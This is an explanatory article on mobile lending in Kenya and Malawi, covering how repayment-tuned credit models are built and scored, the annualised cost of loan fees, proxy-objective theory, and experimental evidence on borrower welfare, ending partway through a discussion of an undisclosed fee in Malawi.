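# Proxy objectives in mobile lending: what happens when credit models are tuned to repayment

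## How lending by phone works

Digital credit is small, short-term lending by mobile phone. The borrower applies for, receives and repays the loan on the phone, and an algorithm decides, often within seconds, whether to lend and how much. According to *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022), digital credit is also distinctive because lenders score applicants on data that banks rarely used, such as past utility payments or phone use. Many of the loans are for a few dollars, and lenders usually require no collateral or paperwork.

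The algorithms predict repayment. Lenders want to be repaid, and repayment is easy to measure because they know within weeks of paying out a loan whether the money came back. It is much harder to tell whether the loan helped the borrower. One household may repay on time by cutting back on food, while another may default on a loan that paid for urgent medicine. A loan's welfare effect is the difference it makes to the borrower's life compared with not getting it, and no lender's records include this. When a regulator or a development funder treats a well-repaid loan book as a sign that borrowers are doing well, repayment serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people tune a system to improve because what they actually want is hard to measure.

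### From M-Shwari to the lending apps

Phone lending first reached a mass market in Kenya. Safaricom, the dominant phone company, launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, in 2007. In November 2012, Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa (now NCBA) added M-Shwari, a savings account that also offers loans. At launch, customers could borrow 100 to 20,000 shillings for 30 days at a fee of 7.5 percent if they had used M-Pesa for at least six months and put some savings into the account (AFI 2012). Most had no credit history, so the bank scored them on their Safaricom phone and M-Pesa records. CGAP's *Top 10 Things to Know About M-Shwari* reports 20.6 million loans to 2.8 million borrowers in the product's early period, when a national survey found only 700,000 Kenyans with a personal bank loan.

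Two Silicon Valley start-ups that lent through smartphone apps, Tala and Branch, entered the market in 2014 and 2015, and many smaller firms followed. Safaricom held the payment records and did not share them with lenders outside the M-Shwari partnership, so these lenders turned to borrowers' text messages. M-Pesa sends a text message after every transaction, and an app with permission to read a phone's messages can rebuild much of the owner's payment history. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, report on nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring firms in Nairobi, where many practitioners regarded this "SMS scraping" as the gold standard. The method takes a good deal of local knowledge. One Kenyan contractor, hired by a Silicon Valley start-up to label 50,000 messages, suggested adding tags for food and sports betting to the client's generic ones.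 A product lead at a bank conceded that the rebuilt record is "not 100% accurate".

The Kenyan government began lending by phone in November 2022, when it launched the Hustler Fund for people whom banks tend to refuse. By July 2026 the fund had lent 90 billion shillings and reached 28 million borrowers, according to government figures in Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026).

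The best cross-country data come from *The Global Findex Database 2025*, which reports a World Bank (2025) survey of about 148,000 adults in 141 economies, carried out during 2024. In Kenya, 32 percent of adults had borrowed from a mobile-money provider in the past year, and 25 percent had no other formal loan. In Ghana and Uganda, 22 percent had borrowed from a mobile-money provider. These shares are unusually high; the figure was 7 percent across Sub-Saharan Africa, the same as in 2021, and 4 percent across all low- and middle-income economies. Men are more likely than women to borrow this way, by 16 percentage points in Kenya. The survey asked separately about other loans received through a phone, and 3 percent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had borrowed only from such sources, though the World Bank could not establish who the lenders were.

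Loans in Kenya are also getting larger. The average loan from lenders supervised by the central bank was 16,341 shillings (roughly $130) in December 2025, up 17.4 percent from a year earlier, according to central-bank data reported in Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food*.

### One loan, step by step

A customer who wants to borrow 1,000 shillings, about $8, from M-Shwari opens the M-Pesa menu on her phone, selects M-Shwari, and enters the amount and her PIN. The money then arrives in her M-Pesa account. The lender made most of the decision when she signed up for the service, by assigning her a credit score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay.

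*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) shows how phone records can yield such a score. Björkegren and Grissen worked with a South American phone company that had moved 7,068 prepaid customers to monthly billing, which is a form of credit. From each customer's calls and texts before the switch, they computed about 5,500 indicators, including whether usage was erratic, whether it followed a monthly cycle (a hint of a salary), and whether other people returned the customer's calls. They then used standard machine-learning methods to find the combinations of indicators that best separated customers who later paid from those who defaulted. The riskiest fifth of customers by their most conservative measure were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth.

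The matching step depends on a repayment label, which records whether a past loan was repaid by a set date. In this case, the company labeled customers as defaulters once a bill was more than 15 days overdue, and 11 percent of customers met that definition. A company with a cutoff of 5 or 90 days would have labeled some of the same customers differently.

Scoring in Nairobi is often simpler than this. Practitioners told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a working model usually has fewer than 20 inputs, and a data scientist at a large bank described using logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. A new lender has no records of who repaid, so its staff begin with a scorecard based on hunches, which one consultant called "expert guesswork". One start-up, given the pseudonym Moonshot in the study, built its first model mainly on how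 much money flowed through an applicant's accounts, reasoning that someone handling 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a loan of 500. Only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. The firm concluded that people with large cash flows did not much mind small penalties and paid when it suited them.

Lenders use one model for new applicants and another for repeat customers. An application score uses whatever outside data the lender can find about a new applicant, while a behavioural score uses a customer's record on earlier loans, which is far more useful. Data scientists compare models by their Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score ranks repayers above defaulters, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking). A data scientist at one bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that he expects about 0.6 from a good model for repeat customers and is content with 0.3 for new applicants.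 Another bank's product lead said that lending on an application score in the Kenyan mass market typically leads to default rates of 20 to 30 percent, and that a good scorecard might reduce this to 15 or 10 percent but no lower. Customers who repay tend to keep repaying, he said, and lenders rely on them to make up for losses on the others.

Before paying out, the lender also checks for fraud and sets a limit. A fraud score estimates whether an applicant is hiding their identity or does not intend to repay. Moonshot, for example, looks for a single handset used for 20 applications in ten days under four phone numbers. On limits, Moonshot's staff described two applicants who could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings. The one whose history called for caution would start with a smaller limit and could work up to the full amount. A data scientist at a bank gave a simpler rule of thumb, under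 which a customer who can afford 1,500 shillings gets a loan of 1,000. M-Shwari bases the first limit on the customer's use of Safaricom services, and later limits on her savings and repayment of earlier loans, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Many lenders use a similar system, called a loan ladder, in which the limit starts low and rises with each loan the borrower repays on time.

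The timetable below shows what happens after the payout and when. It combines the terms in NCBA's *M-Shwari Key Facts Document* (2019) with the fees and tax described on Safaricom's *M-Shwari* page.

| Day | A 1,000-shilling M-Shwari loan |
|---|---|
| 0 | The borrower receives 985 shillings; 15 shillings go to excise tax |
| 30 | The borrower owes 1,075 shillings, including the 7.5 percent fee |
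| 31 | The bank charges a second 7.5 percent fee, plus tax, on any unpaid principal, and locks the borrower's M-Shwari savings up to the amount of the debt |
| 61 | The bank takes what is still outstanding from those savings |
| 120 | The bank reports an unpaid loan to the credit bureaus |

M-Shwari does not restrict the number of loans, so a borrower who pays on time can take another at once. The bank reviews her limit every 90 days. If she does not pay, her limit shrinks and eventually disappears. Other lenders may respond to lateness less automatically. A lender with thousands of overdue accounts has to decide whom to call first and how often, and it can use a collection-priority model, which ranks late borrowers by how much money a call or message is likely to bring in.

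A credit bureau is a company that collects borrowing records from many lenders and sells them back to the industry. Kenya has licensed three. A negative listing is a bureau's record of a default, and because other lenders can see it, one bad loan can keep a borrower from getting credit elsewhere. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite more than 2.6 million Kenyans with a negative listing by 2020, about 15 percent of whom owed less than $2, while Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites 3.2 million, with most of the defaults on mobile loans.

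Each loan product tends to need its own model, so the number of models grows quickly. Moonshot ran at least 15, and one large bank ran at least 25.

### What a 30-day fee costs over a year

A fee of 7.5 percent does not sound like much, and lenders quote it as a flat charge. To compare it with other credit, one has to convert it to an annual rate. On the loan in the timetable, the borrower has the use of 985 shillings and gives up 90 for it (a fee of 75 and tax of 15). The cost for 30 days is therefore 90 ÷ 985, or about 9.1 percent. A year contains 365 ÷ 30, or about 12.2, such periods, so the simple annual rate is

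9.1% × 12.2 ≈ 111%.

This treats the borrower as paying each fee out of pocket. If she instead borrowed more each month to cover the previous fee, the charges would compound:

(1 + 0.091)^12.2 − 1 ≈ 190%.

Without the tax, which goes to the state, the two figures are about 91 and 141 percent. People disagree about what these loans cost partly because they use different conventions. Robinson and colleagues, for example, count a late borrower's second fee as compounding, and describe the annualised fees on M-Shwari and its Tanzanian counterpart as well over 100 percent. Shorter loans can cost much more. Kutchova, a phone loan in Malawi, has a 10 percent fee for 15 days, or a simple annual rate of about 243 percent before late charges.

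An annual rate can also overstate the cost of borrowing, because what people pay depends on how often they borrow. Someone who borrows 1,000 shillings once, to get through a bad week, pays 90 shillings. The high annual figure applies to someone who renews the loan every month and, after twelve loans, has paid 1,080 shillings for the continuous use of 985.

### How researchers tell whether a loan helped

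The lender chooses the borrowers, so comparing them with non-borrowers will not show how loans affect welfare. People with high scores probably had steadier incomes already, and would look better off a year later with or without a loan. Researchers avoid this problem in two main ways.

Under random approval, a lottery decides whether some applicants get a loan, regardless of their score. Winners and losers are alike on average at the start, so a difference between the groups some months later is the effect of access to the loan. Random approval also lets the lender learn whether some of the people it would normally refuse repay. Lenders usually can't learn this because they observe repayment only among people they lend to, a problem called selective labels. However, the lender loses money when the lottery approves bad risks, which may help explain why few lenders have agreed to random approval.

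A regression discontinuity uses a cutoff that the lender already has, so it needs no lottery. M-Shwari gave each new customer a score and lent only to those above a strict cutoff, as Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, explains in its account of a study of the product. People one point above the cutoff differ very little from people one point below it, except that they can borrow. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to running a lottery, provided that applicants cannot push their own scores over the cutoff. The result holds for applicants whose scores are near the cutoff and may not hold for anyone else.

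The review by Robinson and colleagues includes three studies with detailed welfare results. The studies of M-Shwari and Kutchova used a regression discontinuity, and the study of a smartphone lender in Nigeria was a randomised trial. None found statistically significant harm to the average borrower. A minority of borrowers could still have been seriously harmed, and the results do not cover people whom a lender never approved or lenders that would not let researchers in.

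Three possible harms therefore need separate examination. A debt trap is a run of loans in which the borrower takes new loans mainly to pay off old ones and their fees. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that some Kenyans refinance one digital loan with another, and a loan ladder could encourage this. Exclusion occurs when people who would have benefited from a loan can't get one because of their score or a negative listing. They may have few alternatives. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2025), 81 percent of respondents said they would find it difficult to raise $100 in an emergency within 30 days. Aggressive collection covers threats, harassment and the public shaming of late payers. Kenyan borrowers have accused several app lenders of such practices. A model built to maximise repayment or recovered money could lead to any of these harms,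 but so could high fees, poor disclosure or a debt collector's conduct.

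## What the models are told to maximise, and what that leaves out

A lender's records do not show whether a loan helped the borrower, so the lender defines a good loan as one that was repaid. Turning this definition into a lending decision takes several steps.

### From a past loan to a cutoff

The lender first chooses how late a loan must be to count as bad. Open Risk Manual's *Good-Bad Definition* treats this as a design decision, since creditworthiness runs along a spectrum and the model needs two classes. Banks usually wait 90 days. Under European rules, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) summarises them, a borrower is in default when more than 90 days late on a material debt, or earlier if there are other signs of trouble, such as bankruptcy. M-Shwari also reports unpaid loans 90 days after the due date. The Central Bank of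 the UAE starts from 90 days too, but lets institutions choose a shorter period to make their rating models more predictive, and suggests 60 days where defaults are rare. A shorter period gives the model more defaults to learn from, but does not reflect how hard the borrower found it to pay.

The lender then labels each past loan 1 if it was repaid and 0 if it was not. A fitting procedure adjusts the weight on each input until the model's predicted probabilities match these labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model produces r, her estimated probability of repayment. If the model is well calibrated, about 88 of every 100 applicants with an r of 0.88 will repay.

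To get from r to a decision, the lender needs to know what it stands to gain and lose:

expected profit = gain × r − loss × (1 − r)

This profit score appears throughout the research on lending algorithms. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), for example, uses a simple version in which the gain is the interest and the loss is the whole loan. The lender approves anyone whose expected profit is positive, so the cutoff is the r at which expected profit is zero, or loss ÷ (gain + loss).

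Lenders often rank applicants only by r, their likelihood of repayment. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023), which analyses a Nigerian lending experiment, describes this likelihood as a proxy for the lender's expected profit. But a higher likelihood of repayment does not always mean a higher profit. An M-Shwari borrower who pays on day 50 owes a second 7.5 percent fee, and so earns the bank more than one who pays on day 30. A label that counts only repayments made within 15 days of the due date would record the day-50 borrower as a defaulter.

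### Three applicants

Suppose a lender offers 1,000 shillings for a fee of 150, and loses the full 1,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a repayment probability of r = 1,000 ÷ 1,150, or about 0.87. The table shows three invented applicants. The last column gives each loan's welfare effect as the sum of money that would leave the applicant as well off without the loan as with it, allowing for the fee and what happens if she defaults.

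| Applicant | r | Lender's expected profit | Decision | Welfare effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +92.5 | Approve | −40 |
| B | 0.88 | +12 | Approve | +20 |
| C | 0.85 | −22.5 | Refuse | +200 |

The lender makes 104.5 shillings on average from A and B, who together are 20 shillings worse off. If it had also approved C, it would have made 82 shillings and the three borrowers together would have gained 180. The last column has no influence on the decisions, which would be the same if A stood to lose 4,000 shillings.

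C's refusal depends on the assumptions about loss, and lenders often recover something from defaulters. At Monedo, a microlender whose data *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) analyses, the average loan was $375 and a default cost about half of it. If the lender in the example also recovered half, the cutoff would fall to 500 ÷ 650, or 0.77, and C would get her loan. Better debt collection can therefore widen access to credit, whatever its other effects on borrowers. Repeat business can also make C worth approving. If she repays her first loan and then looks as safe as A, the expected profit over two loans is −22.5 + 0.85 × 92.5, or about 56 shillings, so a lender willing to wait for that profit would approve her.

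The Nigerian data suggest that people like C exist. The lender approved some applicants at random, and *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* used the results for 1,618 customers to estimate how the effect of approval on well-being varied with credit score. The clearest gains were among people with low scores, whom the lender would expect to lose money on. The evidence that people like A exist is weaker. The policy that maximised predicted profit had a negative average predicted effect on well-being, but this estimate comes from a simple model of one lender's customers, observed for three months.

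### Four gaps between repayment and welfare

The score estimates whether an applicant will repay if she gets the loan, but not how she would fare without it, so it can't show whether the loan would help her. This hardly matters to the lender, which knows it earns nothing from a loan it does not make. But nobody knows what the borrower would have done without the loan. She might have borrowed from a brother or closed her stall for a week.

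Some researchers argue that many decisions need only a good forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the chance of rain. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* that decisions about people are rarely like this, because the decision can change the outcome. They note that in credit, a higher price can make repayment less likely, and different repayment options can change the default rate. A lender that raised C's fee to cover her risk might therefore lower her r.

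The fee of 150 is income to the lender and a cost to the borrower, so the two have different break-even points. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) models these as separate cutoffs. When the lender's cutoff is higher, people between the two, such as C, would benefit from loans they cannot get.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to prove the more comforting result that, under a mild assumption, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score. However, their lending example measures the borrower's outcome by her future credit score, which goes up if she repays and down if she defaults, so it cannot include someone like A, who will probably repay and will be worse off. Some methods for evaluating models rule her out more directly. The credit-scoring set-up in *Cost-Sensitive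 Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts the lender's cost of a mistake as either part of a credit line or a lost profit, and assumes that approving someone who repays costs nothing.

Researchers can also account for the borrower's interests. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* pairs the bank's profit formula with a table of borrower utilities, from +10 to −5, and proposes that stakeholders and experts agree on the values. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give each applicant a predicted welfare score as well as a profit score. Both approaches need information that lenders do not normally collect.

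A repayment label doesn't record where the money came from. It is the same whether the borrower paid out of business profits, skipped meals or took another loan. A staff member at Moonshot, the Nairobi start-up, told Mwesigwa and colleagues that some customers borrow from five or six lenders at once and decide whom to pay first. For these customers, a lender's label partly reflects the order in which they chose to pay, and repaying one lender may be the reason they fail to repay another.

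Such errors matter more when they follow a pattern than when they are random. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) cites research showing that a model with patterned errors can predict its label well and still be wrong about the outcome of interest. In the best-known case, an American health care program called ImpactPro predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. As Wang and colleagues explain, people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest. Repayment probably has a similar bias. Borrowers who will cut back on almost anything to protect their credit record will tend to have excellent labels, and the label is least informative about their hardship. This is an inference, since lenders do not record what borrowers gave up. Research on how people make decisions with AI, a neighbouring field, has also paid the problem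 little attention. Guerdan (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, identifies five sources of bias in such labels and finds that few of the field's experiments examine them.

A repayment label can miss harm that comes later. Tala's loans run for 21 to 90 days, according to a World Bank list of digital credit products, so the lender knows within months whether a loan was repaid and can soon use that label to retrain its model. But a borrower may repay the first loan on time, take a larger one to restock her kitchen, and default on the fourth. A default can also affect her long after the lender has finished with the loan. In a broadcast that Mwesigwa and colleagues describe, a senior Kenyan official said that a negative listing stays on record for seven years. A lender could catch some of the later defaults by waiting a year before labelling its loans, but it would then be training its models on old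 data, and it still would not know whether borrowers had enough to eat.

### What a Gini coefficient says about defaults

The Gini coefficient, by which data scientists compare credit models, comes from a simpler quantity, the AUC (area under the curve). Pick one repayer and one defaulter at random; the AUC is the probability that the model gives the repayer the better score. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The Gini coefficient is a rescaling of this:

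Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Björkegren and Grissen's phone-record models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.77, or Gini coefficients of 0.22 to 0.54. Models using credit-bureau data on the same phone company's customers had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, or Gini coefficients of at most 0.14.

Lenders have good reason to care how well a model ranks applicants. In an example from *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), a 5 percent improvement in the Gini coefficient raised profit by about $500,000 a month and allowed the lender to accept more applicants. But the Gini coefficient compares repayers and defaulters in pairs, however many of each there are, so it cannot by itself give a default rate.

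A model that only passes or fails applicants might pass 90 percent of good payers and 20 percent of bad ones. The Gini coefficient of such a model is the difference between these two shares, here 0.7. The table shows what happens when 1,000 people apply.

| | If 10% of applicants are bad payers | If 40% are bad payers |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 810 of 900 | 540 of 600 |
| Bad payers approved | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
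| Default rate on approved loans | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The model and its Gini coefficient are the same in both columns, but the default rate is more than five times as high in the second.

A product lead at a bank in Nairobi complained to Mwesigwa and colleagues that 15 to 30 percent of loans defaulted when he lent using scorecards with reported Gini coefficients of 0.80 to 0.85. They write that such coefficients should typically produce default rates of 3 to 6 percent, and that the true coefficients were probably no higher than about 0.25.

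That conversion does not follow from the definition of the Gini coefficient. Multiplying a default rate of 20 to 30 percent among all applicants by one minus the coefficient gives the 3 to 6 percent range, and may be how they arrived at it. This rule of thumb works fairly well when the lender turns away most bad payers and few good ones. For the table above it gives 3 and 12 percent, close to the true figures. It fails when the lender rejects fewer applicants. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are bad payers and the lender approves 900, even a perfect model, with a Gini coefficient of 1, approves 200 bad payers. The default rate is 22 percent, while the rule of thumb gives zero.

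A lender that uses a weak model can also have a low default rate. In Björkegren and Grissen's sample of customers from a South American phone company, only 11 percent defaulted. They calculate that if the company had approved the half that the credit bureau models rated safer, 9.7 percent of those approved would have defaulted, even though those models could barely rank customers by risk. With the phone-based score, the figure would have been 8.3 percent.

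The product lead may still be right to distrust his scorecards, because models often rank people less well in use than in development. A widely sold American tool for predicting sepsis had a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wang and colleagues report that a later study found 0.63. The equivalent Gini coefficient fell from at least 0.52 to 0.26. Lenders also test their models on people they have already approved, who may differ from the next applicants (the problem of selective labels). To find out whether the bank's scorecards rank people less well in use, its staff would need to recalculate the Gini coefficient on the new loans and record what share of applicants they approved, because the default rate alone is not enough to tell.

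One man who had built risk models abroad told Mwesigwa and colleagues that credit scores "literally mean nothing" in Kenya, where having no formal debt can be a sign of good management. More accurate ranking would address part of his complaint, since a model could learn that people without a credit history often repay. But it would not help borrowers who repay loans that harm them, because a model that predicted repayment perfectly would still rank them at the top.

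### Goodhart's law and incomplete objectives

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. In lending, applicants may learn what raises a score and do it without becoming any more able to repay. Wang and colleagues mention Americans who open store credit cards to raise their scores. The lender can also undermine the measure by finding ways to raise repayment that do not make borrowers better off.

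In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the second problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several things, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A machine maximises a target that includes only some of them. Their example is a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the target. Total value rises at first, as the machine makes easy improvements, then falls because further gains in revenue and engagement require less diversity and well-being.

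Their first theorem shows that if the process settles down, everything left out of the target ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose a household spends all its income on food and loan repayments, and the system counts only repayments. As long as the household spends more than the bare minimum on food, moving a shilling from food to repayment improves the target, so the process has not settled. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, provided that the neglected things can fall far enough.

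Neth uses a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization* to show that the same target can help or harm depending on the starting point. Total value in the example is the sum of happiness and beauty, but a machine maximises happiness alone and always ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if it started with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the conditions in the second theorem exclude any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although targets can fail in those cases too.

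He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when at least one neglected thing is currently above its minimum and every achievable state in which that thing hits its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the target then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition plausibly holds for a household that eats adequately, because no loan record would make up for near-starvation. It also suggests how regulation can help without changing the lender's target. A rule that stops lenders from seizing wages or threatening relatives limits how far the borrower's welfare can fall as lenders pursue repayment.

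The theory fits the lending business as a whole much better than it fits a credit model alone. A logistic regression does not change how anyone spends; it makes a prediction that the lender uses to sort applicants. But the lender can also test different limits, fees, reminders and collection methods and keep whichever brings in more money. A single loan limits the damage, because a borrower cannot repay more than she owes, though repeated and growing loans loosen that limit. The theorems also describe where a process ends up and not how quickly it gets there, so they cannot show that any particular lender has harmed its customers.

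A target can fail even if it gives only a little weight to the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay in a state that is useful for reaching its goal or move on to the goal itself. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long wait. If the target gives even a small reward for the useful state, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there forever. Repayment is also a means, at least to a development funder, who wants loans repaid so that the money can go to someone else who needs it. If a fund rewards its managers for repayment itself, they might keep lending to the same safe customers. The mathematics does not show that this happens in lending, but it suggests that adding a welfare goal to a repayment target may not be enough if the repayment part is easier to satisfy.

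Wang and colleagues look beyond lending to criticise "predictive optimization", their term for systems that predict something about a person's future and use the prediction to make decisions about that person. They examined eight such systems, including the American lender Upstart, for seven flaws, among them the gap between prediction and effect, mismatched targets and vulnerability to gaming. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. For Upstart, however, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial for six of the seven flaws. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps in evidence partly to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. They also judge systems mainly by whether they deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, and accept that private firms have more latitude than governments,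 so their criticism may apply less to a lender that promises only to get its money back.

### Error, neglect and conflict of interest

The main objection to describing harmful lending as a problem of proxies is that the model may be maximising what the lender wants. Objective misspecification is a gap between what a system is told to optimise and what the people responsible for it want, or ought to want. If a lender wants profit and its model maximises profit, the lender has specified its objective correctly, though its interests may differ from the borrower's. In that case the harm has the same explanation as when a human moneylender makes a profitable loan that ruins the borrower, and better engineering will not remove it.

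One reply is to define the problem more broadly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans". Borrowers are surely relevant, so a profit-maximising credit model is misaligned on this definition even if it does exactly what its owner wants. This definition captures the moral complaint, but it groups badly built models with those that serve their owners at borrowers' expense, and these need different remedies.

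Problems with a credit model's target can come from error, neglect or conflict of interest. In an error, the target fails to serve the lender's own goal. In neglect, the lender would prefer not to harm borrowers and could avoid the harm cheaply, but has not looked for it. In a conflict of interest, the harm is profitable and the lender would accept it knowingly.

| Question | Error | Neglect | Conflict of interest |
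|---|---|---|---|
| What would fixing the target do to the lender's profit? | Raise it | Change it little | Lower it substantially |
| What did the lender know about the harm? | It may have known only that results were poor | It had not measured the harm | It knew, or had reason to avoid finding out |
| What does it do when shown the evidence? | Corrects the model for its own sake | Makes the change | Carries on until someone makes it stop |

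Moonshot's first model, built on cash flow, was an error, and the firm corrected it without outside pressure. Competition tends to correct such errors because they cost the lender money.

Refusing applicant A would spare her a loss of 40 shillings but cost the lender 92.5 shillings in expected profit. The lender may answer, often rightly, that A applied for the loan and is the best judge of her own interests. For the loan to leave her worse off, she must have misjudged the cost, missed something in the terms or had bad luck that she did not allow for. The conflict between her interests and the lender's is sharper if the lender profits from her mistake or wrote the terms so that she would make it.

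The lender's refusal of C is closer to neglect than to self-interest. The lender would break even on her at a fee of about 176 shillings, and since the loan is worth 200 shillings to her at a fee of 150, she would gladly pay the extra 26 or so. Both sides lose when the lender turns her down. A lender that knew what the loan was worth to her, and could raise the fee without making her less likely to repay, would want to find a price that suited them both.

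Outsiders can rarely see what a lender knew, so the question about profit is the most practical of the three. The answer still needs careful interpretation, because a cheap remedy suggests neglect if the lender has never heard of it, but makes the lender's conduct harder to excuse if the lender has rejected it. People in the same firm may also fall into different categories. A data scientist may not know how borrowers repay, while the manager who sets the collection targets does.

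The answer also depends on the lender's purpose. Kenya's Hustler Fund, for example, has a public one. An engineer at a phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing scores excluded most of the population, so the fund's designers set aside inputs such as betting and account turnover, and the fund did not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. He put its repayment rate at "well below 40%", compared with around 60 percent for the industry's mobile loans. For a private lender, that would be a failure. For the fund, it means a large cost to the taxpayer but leaves open whether borrowers benefited, since someone who keeps the money may be better off than someone who repays. A high repayment rate would not have shown whether they benefited either. Aiming for repayment is therefore an error for a government, even if it may suit a private lender's purpose.

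## What experiments show about borrowers who get the loans

Four studies of phone lending in Africa have measured how access to loans affects welfare. Two, in Kenya and Malawi, compare people on either side of a lender's approval cutoff. The other two, in Nigeria and Kenya, use random approval. Each study found some benefit, and none found that access harmed people on average. Yet surveys and complaints describe hidden fees, debt stress and harassment.

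The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies could have missed quite large harms. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true effect by chance. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, which is the 95 percent confidence interval. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. The detectable harms below are 2.8 times the standard errors in each paper.

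### M-Shwari: some protection against shocks

Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, studied people who opened M-Shwari accounts in early 2015. The bank kept customers' scores secret and at first lent only to those who scored above zero. It then drew a sample of 6,000 customers with scores between −9 and 10, and the researchers reached 4,136 of them by phone 18 months to two years after they had joined. Loans averaged about 480 shillings ($4.80), and borrowers took about 4,000 shillings in total over 18 months.

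Customers below the cutoff could become eligible later by saving with M-Shwari, and many above it never borrowed. In the survey, 34 percent of people above the cutoff reported an M-Shwari loan, compared with 21 percent of those below. The gap is larger in the bank's records, where qualifying at sign-up raised the share who had borrowed by 24 percentage points, from about 30 percent. These loans added to people's other borrowing rather than replacing it.

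Nearly 90 percent of households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a theft or a lost job. Among those below the cutoff, 68 percent had given up some expense as a result. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower for households just above the cutoff, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 12.2 points. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used only scores from −4 to 5, the estimate was 5.2 points and no longer statistically significant. The estimate changed little, so it probably lost significance mainly because the narrower band contains only half as many people. Still, the evidence for the study's main finding is modest.

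Total consumption, savings and assets did not change significantly. In the narrower band, households above the cutoff were 8 percentage points more likely to have taken a child out of school after a shock, which would be a serious harm. But this result may well be due to chance, because the full sample shows almost no difference and the result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

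"No significant change" can cover a wide range of effects. The confidence interval for consumption excludes a fall of more than about 7 percent, but the interval for total debt includes an increase of 9,000 shillings, or about 60 percent of the average debt below the cutoff.

The study's main outcome was the share of households giving up an expense. The study had a good chance of detecting harm only if access to M-Shwari raised that share by at least 8.4 percentage points. Qualifying turned only about 24 people in 100 into borrowers, so if the loans affected only those 24, the share would have had to rise by about 35 points among them.

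### Malawi: two dollars of credit and an undisclosed fee

*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2021) used the same method to study Kutchova, which the phone company Airtel relaunched in July 2019. New customers needed a score of at least 834 to qualify, and those just above the cutoff could borrow 1,000 kwacha, or about $1.40, at a time. The researchers surveyed 3,996 people with scores between 827 and 842, three to nine months after the relaunch. Eligibility raised the share who borrowed by 34 percentage points, but the average eligible person borrowed only about $2 in total.

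Below the cutoff, 55 percent of people were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher just above it. Brailovskaya and colleagues found no significant differences in food security, savings, preparation for emergencies, or the ability to pay for things like school fees and medicine. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. For example, easily accessible savings were $11 lower above the cutoff, but the researchers doubt that the loans caused this because the difference is much larger than the amount borrowed. The result for satisfaction is open to similar doubt, since $2 of credit seems unlikely to change how so many people feel about their finances, though perhaps some of them valued knowing that they could borrow.

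The researchers measured food security in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to how widely people vary. They had a good chance of detecting a fall of 0.24 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The abstract of the published version, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2024), reports no evidence that access to small loans harms "consumers' perceived well-being", which is a narrower claim than that the loans are harmless.

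The same study found clear misconduct. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5 percent, but it charged 12.5 percent when a loan was 15 days old and another 10 percent 15 days later. First-time borrowers learned of the real fee from a text message less than a day before the loan was due, and the researchers discovered it only when they received the loan records. Borrowers repaid 38 percent of loans in full and on time, and another 47 percent in full but late. The researchers calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged the advertised fee.

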